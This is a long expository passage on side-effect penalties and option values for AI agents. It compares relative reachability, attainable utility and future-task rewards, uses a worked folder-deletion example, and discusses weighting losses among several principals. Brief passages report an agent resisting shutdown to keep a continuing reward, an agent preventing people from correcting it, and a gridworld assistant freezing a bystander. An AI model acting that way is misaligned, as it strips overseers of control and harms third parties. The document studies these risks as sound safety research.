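Chowdhury and colleagues trained an asymmetric distance on recorded episodes. Training increased distances in general but kept the distance between consecutive moments at 1 or less. Since no recording showed an agent climbing out of the ice, nothing limited the distance from the ice back out. On four simulated tasks in which the hazard was the main difficulty, a planner using this distance succeeded 88.9% of the time, while one using a symmetric distance succeeded 61.1% of the time. Both planners considered the same eight possible futures for each plan. The planner was protecting its own goal and not other people's property, but side-effect penalties can also make the mistake of treating distance as symmetric. A folder that takes a second to delete may take a week to rebuild. Unreachability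 avoids this mistake because it measures the distance back to the baseline, whereas a count of changed files or cells is the same in either direction.

A distance learned this way depends on what the recordings contain. If nobody restores a backup in them, a recoverable deletion could look permanent. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function to increase as time passes, so that states with more broken vases get higher values, and penalised the agent for increasing it. They noted the opposite problem with recordings of someone who repairs pottery, where broken vases come before whole ones, so mending would look like damage. They used random behaviour instead, which is unlikely to mend anything but may not explore a complicated environment well.

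In tests, breaking a hundred vases raised the function's value about 100 times as much as breaking one. The method also needs no baseline. But because it penalises any irreversible change, including changes people make, it could again lead the agent to interfere.

### Criticisms of the three choices

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale each have serious unsolved problems.

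Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, since an agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues raised a similar problem with the stepwise baseline in their earlier paper. An agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome is a crash. A penalty that counts gains would even penalize it for steering. The future-task paper argues that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe, and that the agent is not to blame for harm it did not cause. This is reasonable for a bystander but not for a driver, whose job is to prevent the crash.

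Some recent work uses other reference points. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action in proportion to the rate at which it does harm compared with a reference action, which designers can choose or take from an existing policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. That proposal is meant for judging performance, not measuring side effects, but handing control to a human is clearly a better default for an agent driving on a highway than letting go of the wheel.

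Offsetting is a problem for every baseline so far because it is desirable in some cases and not in others. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step that was only a means to the task, such as opening the door, from undoing the goal of the task, such as saving the vase. The stepwise baseline discourages both, while the inaction baseline encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. The continuing reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and many tasks have no clear point of completion. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to identify the task's consequences and protecting only those from being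 undone, but they do not have a version for tasks without a definite goal.

A major objection to deviation measures is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. An agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste would choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Scaling the penalty doesn't fix this, because a high penalty would shut the plant and a low one would still favour the poison. Likewise, an agent penalised for each file it deletes would rather delete one irreplaceable record than a thousand cached images. Attainable utility can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones if the auxiliary goals reflect what people care about, but then someone has to specify those goals, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

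In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. The agent then either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to distinguish minor changes from disastrous ones. Results from SafeLife partly address this criticism, because the penalty based on attainable utility still allowed useful work, while the one that counted changed cells usually did not.

The penalty's scale, λ, is hard to set by trial. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow enough to miss. If only values between 0.62 and 0.68 work well, a designer who lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.1 will go from an agent that does nothing at 0.7 to one that causes damage at 0.6.

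Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive the penalty's scale instead of tuning it. In their model, the agent starts out unsure of its true goal and has a fixed chance p of learning it at each step. Until then, the best policy maximises the expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average loss, relative to a baseline, in what the agent could achieve once it knows the goal. The scale is 1/9 if the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average (p = 0.1), and 1 if they expect to correct it after two. The penalty is also close to an option value, because it weights the loss of future choices by the chance of learning which one is right. But the derivation requires a list of possible goals with their probabilities, and assumes that the agent learns the whole truth at once and can do nothing to learn it sooner.

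Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the scale while the agent works. They raise it after harmful outcomes and lower it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a chosen target. This method suits frequent small harms better than a single irreversible loss, because the scale responds to harm only after the agent has caused some.

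Low impact still has no settled definition. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, found many unresolved difficulties in defining it and in achieving it. Side-effect penalties have so far had little influence on how developers train language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in tests, for example by having another language model imitate the agent's tools.

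## Side-effect penalties rewritten as option values

Side-effect penalties and option values both lower the score of an agent's action for the future choices it removes. Writing them in the same notation shows where they differ and what each choice of penalty assumes about other people's needs.

### A formula that covers both

Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of what they call a value-difference measure:

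d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

As before, s is the agent's state, s′ is the baseline and V is the value still attainable. Each source of value x is a state in relative reachability and a goal in attainable utility. Its weight is wₓ, and f determines whether losses, gains or both count.

Now suppose the principal will reveal tomorrow which goal x matters, and that each goal has probability p(x). If the agent acts today, it will pursue that goal from s, and if it waits, from s′. A discount factor γ converts tomorrow's value into today's. Acting today therefore has an expected future loss of

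L = γ Σₓ p(x) [Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)]

The agent should act only if its gain today is larger than L. L is a value-difference measure in which the weights are probabilities, f leaves each difference unchanged, and γ replaces the scaling factor that designers would otherwise have to tune.

In the folder case, an agent that keeps the folder can still gain $95 by deleting it tomorrow if it is junk, and preserves $400 if the colleague needs it. Over one day γ is practically 1, so L is 0.8 × $95 + 0.2 × $400, or $156. Deleting today gains $100, which is $56 less than L, the same difference as before.

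Only $61 of that $156 is quasi-option value. Another $15 is what Traeger calls simple option value, and the remaining $80 is the colleague's expected loss, which the ordinary now-or-never test already includes. A designer who charges the full $156 should therefore compare it with the $100 gained today, because comparing it with the now-or-never value of $20 would count the $80 twice.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Future-task reward | Expected future loss L |
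|---|---|---|---|---|
| What x stands for | Any state | A chosen goal | A state to reach in a later task | A goal the principal may turn out to have |
| Weights | Equal | Equal | Probabilities, all set equal | Probabilities |
| Differences counted | Losses | Losses and gains, both as harm | Losses, if there is a baseline | Losses minus gains |
| Scale | Tuned | Tuned | Tuned | Discount factor |

### Ten files

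The choice of weights matters most when some things are replaceable and others are not. Suppose a disk holds n files, and the agent can delete files but not create them. It can reach 2ⁿ sets of remaining files at the start and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ after deleting k files. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, as it did for the vases, regardless of which files were deleted.

Let n be ten. One file is the only copy of a laboratory's measurements, and losing it would cost $400 if anyone needed it. The other nine are cached images, which their owner could regenerate for $1 each. Each file has a 20% chance of being needed. To keep the sums simple, we ignore discounting and assume that disk space will be worth nothing after today.

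| Files deleted | Relative reachability charge | Expected future loss |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements | 0.5 | $80 |
| The nine images | 0.998 | $1.80 |
| The measurements, once the images are gone | 0.001 more | $80 more |

No scaling factor corrects this. Suppose the user would gain $50 from deleting the measurements and another $50 from deleting all nine images. The agent should delete the images and keep the measurements. It will delete the images only if the scaling factor is below about $50.10, but keep the measurements only if the factor is above $100. If the images are already gone, the factor has to be above $51,200 for the agent to keep the measurements.

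Attainable utility would give the right penalties if designers gave it one goal per file, weighted each goal by the chance that someone will need the file, and measured the loss in dollars. (Strictly, x is a complete list of the files people will need, and there are 1,024 such lists. The sum over lists reduces to a sum over files because the losses add up.) With equal weights and one point per file, the penalty is 0.1 for the measurements and 0.9 for the images. The error therefore comes from the weights and units, which designers could change while keeping the rest of the method.

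Relative reachability does better if the agent can regenerate the images itself. Every set of images is then still reachable, so the penalty is zero for deleting the images and 0.5 for deleting the measurements. But the penalty doesn't account for repairs that only other people can make, or for how much anyone would miss a file.

### Gains, losses and the baseline

An action can help under one goal and do harm under another. Suppose an agent converts a shared database to a new format. The conversion has a 90% chance of making later work worth $50 more, and a 10% chance of causing a $200 loss because someone needs an old program that can no longer read the data. The expected loss is $20 and the expected gain is $45, so L is −$25, which favors converting. A penalty based only on losses would be $20, while one that also treats gains as harm would be $65.

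When gains offset losses, the choice of baseline usually doesn't affect the agent's decisions. The value of doing nothing from the start is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it lowers every plan's score equally. The 2022 derivation by Turner and colleagues therefore holds for any baseline policy. The choice does affect decisions if f treats gains and losses differently, or if the baseline depends on the agent's earlier actions, as the stepwise baseline does.

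A drawback of counting gains is that an agent can also gain by stopping other people's irreversible actions. In a two-state example from Krakovna and colleagues, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the move keeps both states available but briefly delays anyone who wants the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a reason to let the move happen only if its next task is more than 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first.

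The sushi problem recurs here because the future-task reward doesn't count what the customer loses by going hungry while the agent keeps his dish available. Including his loss from waiting in the option value would lead the agent to leave the dish alone, but someone would have to estimate that loss. A penalty that counts only losses relative to a do-nothing baseline avoids the interference without requiring any information about the customer.

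Gains in ability can also be dangerous in themselves. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing its environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, to better pursue its current objective. Their formula cannot penalize this, because it assumes that the agent will receive the true goal whatever it does. Penalizing gains in ability is a crude remedy, but it covers this case.

### Scale and timing

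For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest scaling factor that still let the agent complete its task. This assumes the task is worth completing. If the task is to delete the unlabelled folder today, the agent will do it at any factor below 0.64 ($100 divided by $156), so the rule picks a factor below that. A penalty scaled this way can make the agent choose a gentler method but can never make it leave the task undone, whereas L can because it is in the same units as the gain.

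The formula for L assumes that the principal reveals the goal tomorrow, whereas Turner and colleagues assume a fixed chance of learning it at each step, written h here to distinguish it from p(x). In their derivation, the agent discounts later steps by (1 − h)γ instead of γ, since it may know the goal by then.

Their scale of h/(1 − h) is only 1/9 when h is 0.1. This looks lenient, but the agent pays the charge again at every step until it learns the goal. For a permanent loss of $1, the payments add up to

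hγ / (1 − (1 − h)γ)

which is the average present value of a dollar on the day the goal becomes known. With γ at 0.99, that is 91 cents. If h is 1, so that the answer comes at the next step, the total is γ, as in the formula for L. Under the stepwise baseline the agent pays only once for each effect, so the matching scale would be about 0.91. A designer who copied the 1/9 into a stepwise penalty would undercharge by a factor of about eight.

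Value-difference penalties also make sense only if the agent will know the goal before it has to choose, because they average the values of the best plan for each goal. Suppose the colleague can never say whether she needs the folder. The agent would then have to pick one plan for both possibilities, and the most it could gain by waiting is the $15 from deleting tomorrow. The future loss from deleting today is $80 plus $15, or $95, so deleting today for $100 is right. A probability-weighted penalty would still be $156. The $61 excess is exactly the quasi-option value of learning whether she needs the folder, which the agent cannot do in this case.

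### The closest existing penalty

The future-task reward is the existing penalty closest to L, because Krakovna and colleagues derived it from the expected value of a later task. They draw that task from a probability distribution F, so the weights are probabilities. They also treat the discount factor γ as the chance that the current task continues, so a new task arrives with probability 1 − γ at each step. An agent that stays in one state forever therefore collects (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the value of future tasks, the same as if it had stopped there at once.

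In this setup, a plain reward for reversibility is the special case in which F puts all its probability on the starting state. This amounts to assuming that the only thing anyone could want later is to have everything back as it was.

The future-task reward differs from L in its inputs. It gives every goal the same probability and a value of one point, and Krakovna and colleagues searched for the scaling factor among values from 0.3 to 1,000. They suggest that designers could instead learn F from human feedback. That would provide better probabilities, but the designers would still need to specify how much each goal is worth.

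Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use a formula even closer to L, though it rewards help as well as penalizing harm. They criticize earlier methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities. At the end of its task, their agent receives an extra reward of γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s), where each V is a possible value function for other people or agents who will act afterwards and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the agent counts their interests, and it can differ between these people or agents. If α₂ and the coefficient on the agent's own reward are both 1, the agent makes the same choices as one that has L subtracted from its reward.

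Because the penalty applies only at the end, an agent that has made things worse for others can avoid it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if it does not discount future rewards, every step carries a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. They also propose a version that gives no credit for improving on the starting state, but point out that an agent could still do harm under it and then do just enough good to cancel the harm.

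### When a larger menu is worth more

Economists have studied the value of keeping choices open apart from any particular forest or factory. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and one object from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she finds every menu at least as good as any part of it. Kreps adds one condition: if adding some objects to a menu brings her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings her nothing either. For a finite number of objects, she then values a menu A as if she were unsure of her own future tastes:

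U(A) = Σₓ p(x) max u(a, x)

Here u(a, x) is what object a is worth to her under taste x, and max picks the best object in A. If A is everything the agent could still achieve from state s, the expression equals the sum of p(x)Vₓ(s) in L. People who give something up to keep options open therefore act as though they assigned option values, even if they could not name the future needs they have in mind.

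A larger menu is worth more only if the person choosing might plausibly prefer the added option to the existing ones. Suppose the colleague's folder exists in two identical copies. She loses nothing if the first is deleted, but deleting the second has an expected loss of $80. Relative reachability gives the first deletion a penalty of 0.5 and the second a penalty of 0.25, because it counts the sets of files that remain possible, not what anyone could do with them.

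The person must also learn something before she chooses. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information the decision-maker expects to receive, and uses the idea to explain why people hold cash and delay irreversible investments. For example, a user has a report in two formats and can send a client only one of them tomorrow. The client can open only one format, with a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. A report the client can open is worth $100.

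| Chance that the user learns the format first | Value of keeping both files | Value of keeping only A | Expected loss from deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 50% | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| 0% | $60 | $60 | $0 |

If no information will arrive, the user will send format A, so the agent can delete the other file without loss. Relative reachability would assign the same penalty in all three rows.

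But more options do not always make information more valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, describes a doctor who can leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If the insurer also allows surgery, knowing more about the injury becomes at least as valuable as before, because surgery replaces only one of the existing choices, and only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture. If the insurer instead allows gentle exercises, which are tolerable when the doctor is unsure, the exercises replace both existing choices over a range of beliefs. Within that range, a test that shifts the doctor's beliefs only slightly is now worthless. Whitmeyer also proves that removing options never makes information more valuable in general, unless either all the removed options or all the remaining ones were already inferior.

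The folder case shows the same effect if the agent will also be able to compress the folder tomorrow, which gains $60 if the folder is junk and costs the colleague $20 if she needs it. Without her answer, compressing would be worth $44, compared with $15 for deleting. With her answer, the agent would never compress. The new option therefore cuts quasi-option value from $61 to $32 and raises simple option value from $15 to $44, while L stays at $156. A designer who charged only quasi-option value would nearly halve the price of deletion, though the colleague would lose as much from it as before.

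What people choose to keep does not reveal every number in the formula. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of menu choice cannot separate beliefs from tastes. A colleague who would pay up to $80 to keep the folder may see a 20% chance of losing $400 or a 40% chance of losing $200. The difference does not affect today's decision, but if the agent later learns that she will certainly need the folder, the right charge is $400 in the first case and $200 in the second. Sadowski's solution is to observe how people's choices between menus change with outside circumstances, such as whether an audit is due.

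### Charging without beliefs

Turner and colleagues concede that a designer who does not know the true goal will also find it hard to specify probabilities over goals. They suggest that existing penalties work reasonably well whatever those probabilities are, though they have not proved it.

Their experiments partly support this. They trained an agent with attainable utility preservation, using 20 random goals, in the earlier gridworlds with the crate and the person. They then revealed a new goal at step 10 and scored how well each agent could do under it overall. The penalized agent did better on 780 of 1,000 random new goals in the crate gridworld but on only 493 in the person gridworld, though its average score there was slightly higher.

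Two further goals tested whether keeping options open helps when designers are wrong about what is harmful. Under a goal that punished the side effect, the penalized agent scored 472 points more with the crate and 495 more with the person. Under the opposite goal, it scored only 2 and 20 points less, so keeping options open risked a small loss to avoid a much larger one. The tests are weaker evidence about which formula is right, because a version without the absolute value produced the same behavior even though it penalized gains in ability and rewarded losses, the reverse of what the derivation calls for.

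Designers may also find it easier to set an upper limit on a probability than to estimate it. Suppose they list 1,000 possible goals, all measured in dollars, and are confident that none has a probability above 1%. A penalty that counts only losses and weights the goals equally gives each a weight of 0.1%, so multiplying the penalty by 10 makes it at least as large as the expected loss. But if a single goal might have a probability of 20%, the penalty has to be multiplied by 200, and the agent may then do almost nothing.

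Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on how someone has divided up the world. If the laboratory splits its measurements into ten files, the relative reachability penalty for losing them rises from 0.5 to 0.999, though the loss is the same. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' worst-case reward, which uses the lowest value under any possible goal, requires only a list of goals, but it depends on where each goal's scale has its zero. Suppose an intact folder scores $400 when the colleague needs it and a deleted one scores zero. The worst case after waiting is then the $95 from a junk folder, while deletion earns $100 plus a worst case of zero, so the agent deletes. If the intact folder instead scores zero and the deleted one −$400, the agent waits. Adding a constant to a goal's scores like this does not change L.

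An option value is wrong when its probabilities are wrong. For the folder, the true chance of 20% is far above the 1.6% at which waiting becomes better, so the estimate has plenty of room for error. But an estimate of 1% gives a charge of $98.05, and the agent deletes the folder. The most dangerous mistake is to leave out a use, because L then includes no charge for destroying it. A penalty that counts every state still includes some charge, even for a use that nobody has thought of.

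Krakovna and colleagues propose combining the two methods by starting with a side-effect penalty and correcting it with human feedback. On the disk with ten files, the agent could first charge $80 for each file, as if it were the only copy. It could then lower the charge for each image to 20 cents once the owner explains that she can regenerate them.

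## When one deletion costs different principals different amounts

So far the example has involved one colleague with one set of needs. Most servers have many users, and a deletion that is harmless to one can be serious for another. The table changes one fact about the colleague at a time. Throughout, deleting the folder today is worth $100 to the user, and each day of delay reduces that by $5.

| Colleague | Expected loss if the agent deletes today | Advantage of asking first |
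|---|---|---|
| As first described | $80 | $56 |
| The folder is worth $150 to her, not $400 | $30 | $6 |
| She has a 1% chance of needing it, not 20% | $4 | −$1.95 |
| She could rebuild it for $100 | $20 | −$4 |
| She would need it only next year, and counts a dollar then as 50 cents now | $40 | $16 |
| She can answer only after 18 days | $80 | −$12 |

The folder is the same in every row, so any fixed penalty for deleting it would be wrong for some of these people. Each person's loss depends on facts the agent can't see on the disk, such as who keeps a private backup and who is on leave. If several of these people use the folder, the agent also has to combine their losses somehow.

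### An option belongs to someone

Most side-effect penalties, including the one based on attainable utility, measure what the agent itself can still do. That is a poor guide to what people can still do if their permissions differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent has an administrator's password and can restore a deleted folder from a snapshot that ordinary users can't open. Deleting the folder barely changes what the agent can do, so the penalty is close to zero. But a user whose work was in the folder can't recover it herself once the agent is gone.

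Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this difference in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares a meal and another cooks afterwards. The first agent either ignored the next cook, considered future tasks as if it would do them itself, or considered the next cook's own prospects. Each cell lists the first agent's extra steps, then the next cook's. "Never" means the next cook cannot finish.

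| Scene | Ignores the next cook | Counts its own future tasks | Counts the next cook's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, never | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, never | 1, never | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, never | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The agent closed the fridge even when it considered only its own future. But it has no allergy, so it wiped the kitchen down only when the next cook needed it disinfected, and it is tall, so it left the salt on the top shelf. The middle method is a simplified version of the future-task reward, without a baseline. The considerate agent was also given correct information about the next cook, so the test shows how useful that information is but not how an agent could get it, which is the hard part in practice. *Planning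 to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines harmful side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act, for programs that plan from an explicit description of the available actions.

A person can also lose influence even when everything she wants stays reachable in principle. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this with "empowerment", the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state that follows. If the same thing happens whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random layouts of a small gridworld with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. The bystander had less influence than she would have had beside an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's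 abilities and training.

Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When it tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, it froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user, and she lost influence in 96% of layouts. When it tried to increase the user's empowerment, she lost influence in 27%. The lower figure may make the assistant look less harmful than it was, because a random assistant with the same powers would presumably sometimes freeze her too.

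Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where she had been losing out and did not change it significantly in the others, but the user earned less reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that empowerment may also count control over things that nobody wants to control. Relative reachability has a similar weakness, since it gives a useless state as much weight as a valuable one.

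### How much weight to give someone else's loss

With a separate caring coefficient, or weight, αᵢ for each person i, the reward that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent at the end of its task becomes

α₁r₁ + γ Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) Vᵢⱼ(s)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for its last step, α₁ is the weight on that reward, and j indexes person i's possible value functions. If the others work at the same time as the agent, the agent instead receives a weighted share of their expected rewards at every step.

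In a gridworld test of the second version, two agents each need the same key to build a box. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point. If it leaves with the key, the second agent can never finish and loses 90. The first agent therefore returns the key once the weight it gives the second agent's points exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8, so the first agent does that only at weights above 1. In both cases, the threshold is the number of points the first agent gives up divided by the number the second agent is spared.

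For the folder, asking first costs the user $24 and saves the colleague $80. The agent therefore waits if it gives her loss a weight above 24/80, or 0.3, and deletes at once if the weight is lower. At weights between 0.25 and 0.3, it would respect her answer if it already had it, but will not wait a day to get it.

Quasi-option value changes more than proportionally with the colleague's weight, w. For w from 0.24 to 1, it is 0.2 × ($400w − $95), so halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from $61 to $21. A designer who calculated the price at equal weight and then halved it would charge $30.50, which is $9.50 too much.

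Giving one person a very high weight can harm somebody else. In another of the gridworlds, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. The agent crosses the garden when it gives the owner a weight of zero, and walks around it at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. It builds the fence because the owner's 20-point loss now counts as 200, more than the 50 points it gives up.

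Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that it may be hard to choose coefficients that correct for this. Dollars provide a common scale for the folder, but $80 may mean more to an intern than to a director.

### Sums, the worst-off, vetoes and payments

A weighted sum is only one way to combine losses. In a further test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, six agents entered the same room through different doors, and the first agent decided where to leave a doll that they all wanted. When the first agent maximized the average future return, it left the doll near the majority. When it maximized the lowest return, it left the doll where the farthest agent had the shortest possible walk. When it got no credit for improving on the starting state, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse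 for one agent. When it considered only its own future, it left the doll by its own door.

A rule that considers only the worst-off person rules out deleting the folder today, because the colleague would expect to lose $80. But it ranks asking first and never deleting equally, since she gains nothing from either. It needs a tie-breaker, such as the gain to the next-worst-off person. It would also rule out a $1 million gain to the user if the colleague expected to lose a dollar.

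Weighting people differently can also backfire under a rule that protects the worst-off person. The 2021 version of "Be Considerate" multiplies each person's expected value by her caring coefficient and then takes the lowest result. A higher coefficient gives a person more priority, as intended, when values are negative, as they are when every step subtracts a point, but it gives her less priority when values are positive. If two people have weighted values of 10 and 12, doubling the first person's coefficient raises hers to 20, and the agent prioritizes the second person instead.

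A veto would let the colleague block the deletion, while compensation would let the agent delete the folder and pay for the damage. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed analysed this choice in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take a thing must pay a price its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it and pay an amount that a court or another outsider sets. Some things are inalienable, so even the owner may not sell them. Similarly, a company might forbid everyone to delete its audit logs.

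In the folder case, either rule can lead to the right decision without anyone choosing a weight:

- Under a property rule, the user would pay at most $24 to avoid waiting for an answer, and the colleague would want at least $80 to give up the folder today. They make no deal, so the agent asks.
- Under a liability rule that pays the colleague $400 if she turns out to need the folder, deleting today is worth $100 − $80, or $20, to the user. Asking is worth $76, so even an agent that served only the user would ask.

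The agent would delete today if the compensation were below $120, which is 0.3 times $400. Low compensation therefore has the same effect on the decision as a low weight, though the colleague at least receives the money.

Vetoes work badly when many people each have a small stake. Suppose 20 people share the folder, and each has an independent 5% chance of needing it and losing $10 if it is gone. If the agent deletes it today and compensates everyone in full, the expected gain is $90. If anyone can veto the deletion, the agent can delete the folder tomorrow only if nobody needs it. There is a 36% chance of that, so the expected gain is about $34. People with a veto could sell their consent, but each would have a reason to hold out for most of the gain. Calabresi and Melamed gave this as a reason to use liability rules when somebody would otherwise have to bargain with many owners.

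Compensation is also difficult because the agent has destroyed the evidence needed to establish the loss. A colleague could falsely claim that an empty folder had held a year's work, or could lose a year's work and be unable to prove it.

The two rules also measure value differently. Under a veto, the relevant amount is what the colleague would accept to give up the folder. If she had to buy its protection, it would be what she would pay. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 that people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. A gap of that size can change the decision. Suppose the colleague, if she needs the folder, would pay $100 to keep it but would want $200 to give it up. Her expected loss is $20 based on what she would pay and $40 based on what she would accept, and the agent should wait only if the loss exceeds $24.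 Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so using it gives richer principals more say.

Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling suggested in 2001 that part of the gap comes from irreversibility. A seller who may later learn that she needed the thing asks for more, and a buyer who may regret the purchase offers less. If the colleague names a price before she knows whether she needs the folder, her price may already include some option value. An agent that added quasi-option value to it would then count that part twice.

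### When people have a reason to exaggerate

An assistance game is a model in which a machine acts for a person and has to work out from her behavior what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different rewards. The machine maximizes W(R₁, …, R_N), where each R is one person's reward and W is a function chosen by the designer, such as the sum or the minimum of the rewards.

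An agent and its only user share an interest in the agent learning the truth, but when the agent serves several people, each would like it to favor her. Suppose the colleague does need the folder, but would lose only $60 without it. The agent should delete it tomorrow, because the space will then be worth $95. If she says she would lose $400, the agent keeps the folder, which saves her $60 at the user's expense.

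Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this problem. Suppose there are more than two possible outcomes and people care mainly about what the machine will do. Then the only deterministic rule that gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do is to let one person decide. With two outcomes, such as deleting the folder or keeping it, a majority vote also works, but it ignores how much each voter stands to lose.

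The standard remedy in economics is to charge each person for the loss her report causes everyone else. The colleague would have to pay $95 to keep the folder. She would pay if she stood to lose $400 but not if she stood to lose $60, so she has no reason to lie about her loss. The drawback is that she has to pay to keep her own work.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) look for a remedy that needs no money. They first show that when a machine learns from several people's demonstrations by a common method, a person can quickly compute the demonstration that shifts the result most in her favor, so difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation. Their real-world example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users taught in under a day to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages.

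Their solution is to learn from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. If she cares enough about those consequences, she would lose more by lying than she could gain. In a vote between three people on three alternatives, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when she cares as much about the direct result of her own choice as about the group's result. A colleague who had to give up some of her own storage quota to keep the folder would have less reason to exaggerate.

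According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), later work has applied similar ideas to language models. It studies how to get truthful reports from people with conflicting values and how much weight to give each person.

### Why individual option values do not add up

Even if everyone reports honestly, an agent can't find the value of waiting by adding up what waiting is worth to each person. Two small cases show why. In both, waiting costs nothing, everyone's dollars count equally, and the agent will learn tomorrow how a deletion would turn out.

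In the first case, deletion is equally likely to gain A $1 or lose her $1, and it has the opposite effect on B. If only A counted, the agent would wait to learn the effect and delete only if she gained, so waiting would be worth $0.50. The same would be true if only B counted. But the two effects always cancel, so nothing the agent could learn would change the total, and the joint quasi-option value is zero.

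In the second case, deletion gives A either nothing or $2, with equal chances, and costs B $1. An agent that counted only A would always be willing to delete, and one that counted only B never would, so learning A's gain in advance is worth nothing to either. The combined effect is a loss of $1 or a gain of $1. An agent that counts both should wait to find out which, and waiting is worth $0.50.

| Quasi-option value | A alone | B alone | Both, one shared decision | Both, separate files |
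|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $1 |
| Second case | $0 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |

The individual values do add up in the last column, where A and B have separate files and each is affected only by what happens to her own, because the agent can make the best choice for each of them independently. With a shared folder, it has to make one choice for both, and the choice with the best total may not be the best for either.

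Adding up separate charges for each principal's quasi-option value would therefore give a total that is $1 too high in the first case and $0.50 too low in the second. Expected losses, however, can be added without this error. If one colleague expects to lose $80 and another $30, the total is $110, whether or not their files are separate.

Splitting a shared folder by owner simplifies the calculation and can improve the result. In the first case, the agent can gain $1 by deleting only the file whose owner benefits, whereas a single decision for the whole folder gains nothing. The decisions for each owner are no longer independent if the agent has to free a fixed amount of space, because keeping A's files may then mean deleting B's.

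### Groups that decide in stages

The value of waiting also depends on who will decide later. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022), in *Group-Managed Real Options*, model a group that votes on when to start a project and when to abandon it. The members see the same news but disagree about the project's prospects. No member, even the median one, would always make the same choices as the group. The group invests later than one person would, and may reject a project that most of its members would take on alone.

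Suppose three partners can start a project for $1,000 and will then receive one of three equally likely kinds of news. Each partner thinks a different kind of news would make the project worth $12,000, and that the project should stop after the other two. Acting alone, any of them would expect a profit of $12,000/3 − $1,000, or $3,000. As a group, they would vote two to one to stop the project, whatever the news was. All three can foresee this, so they vote against starting.

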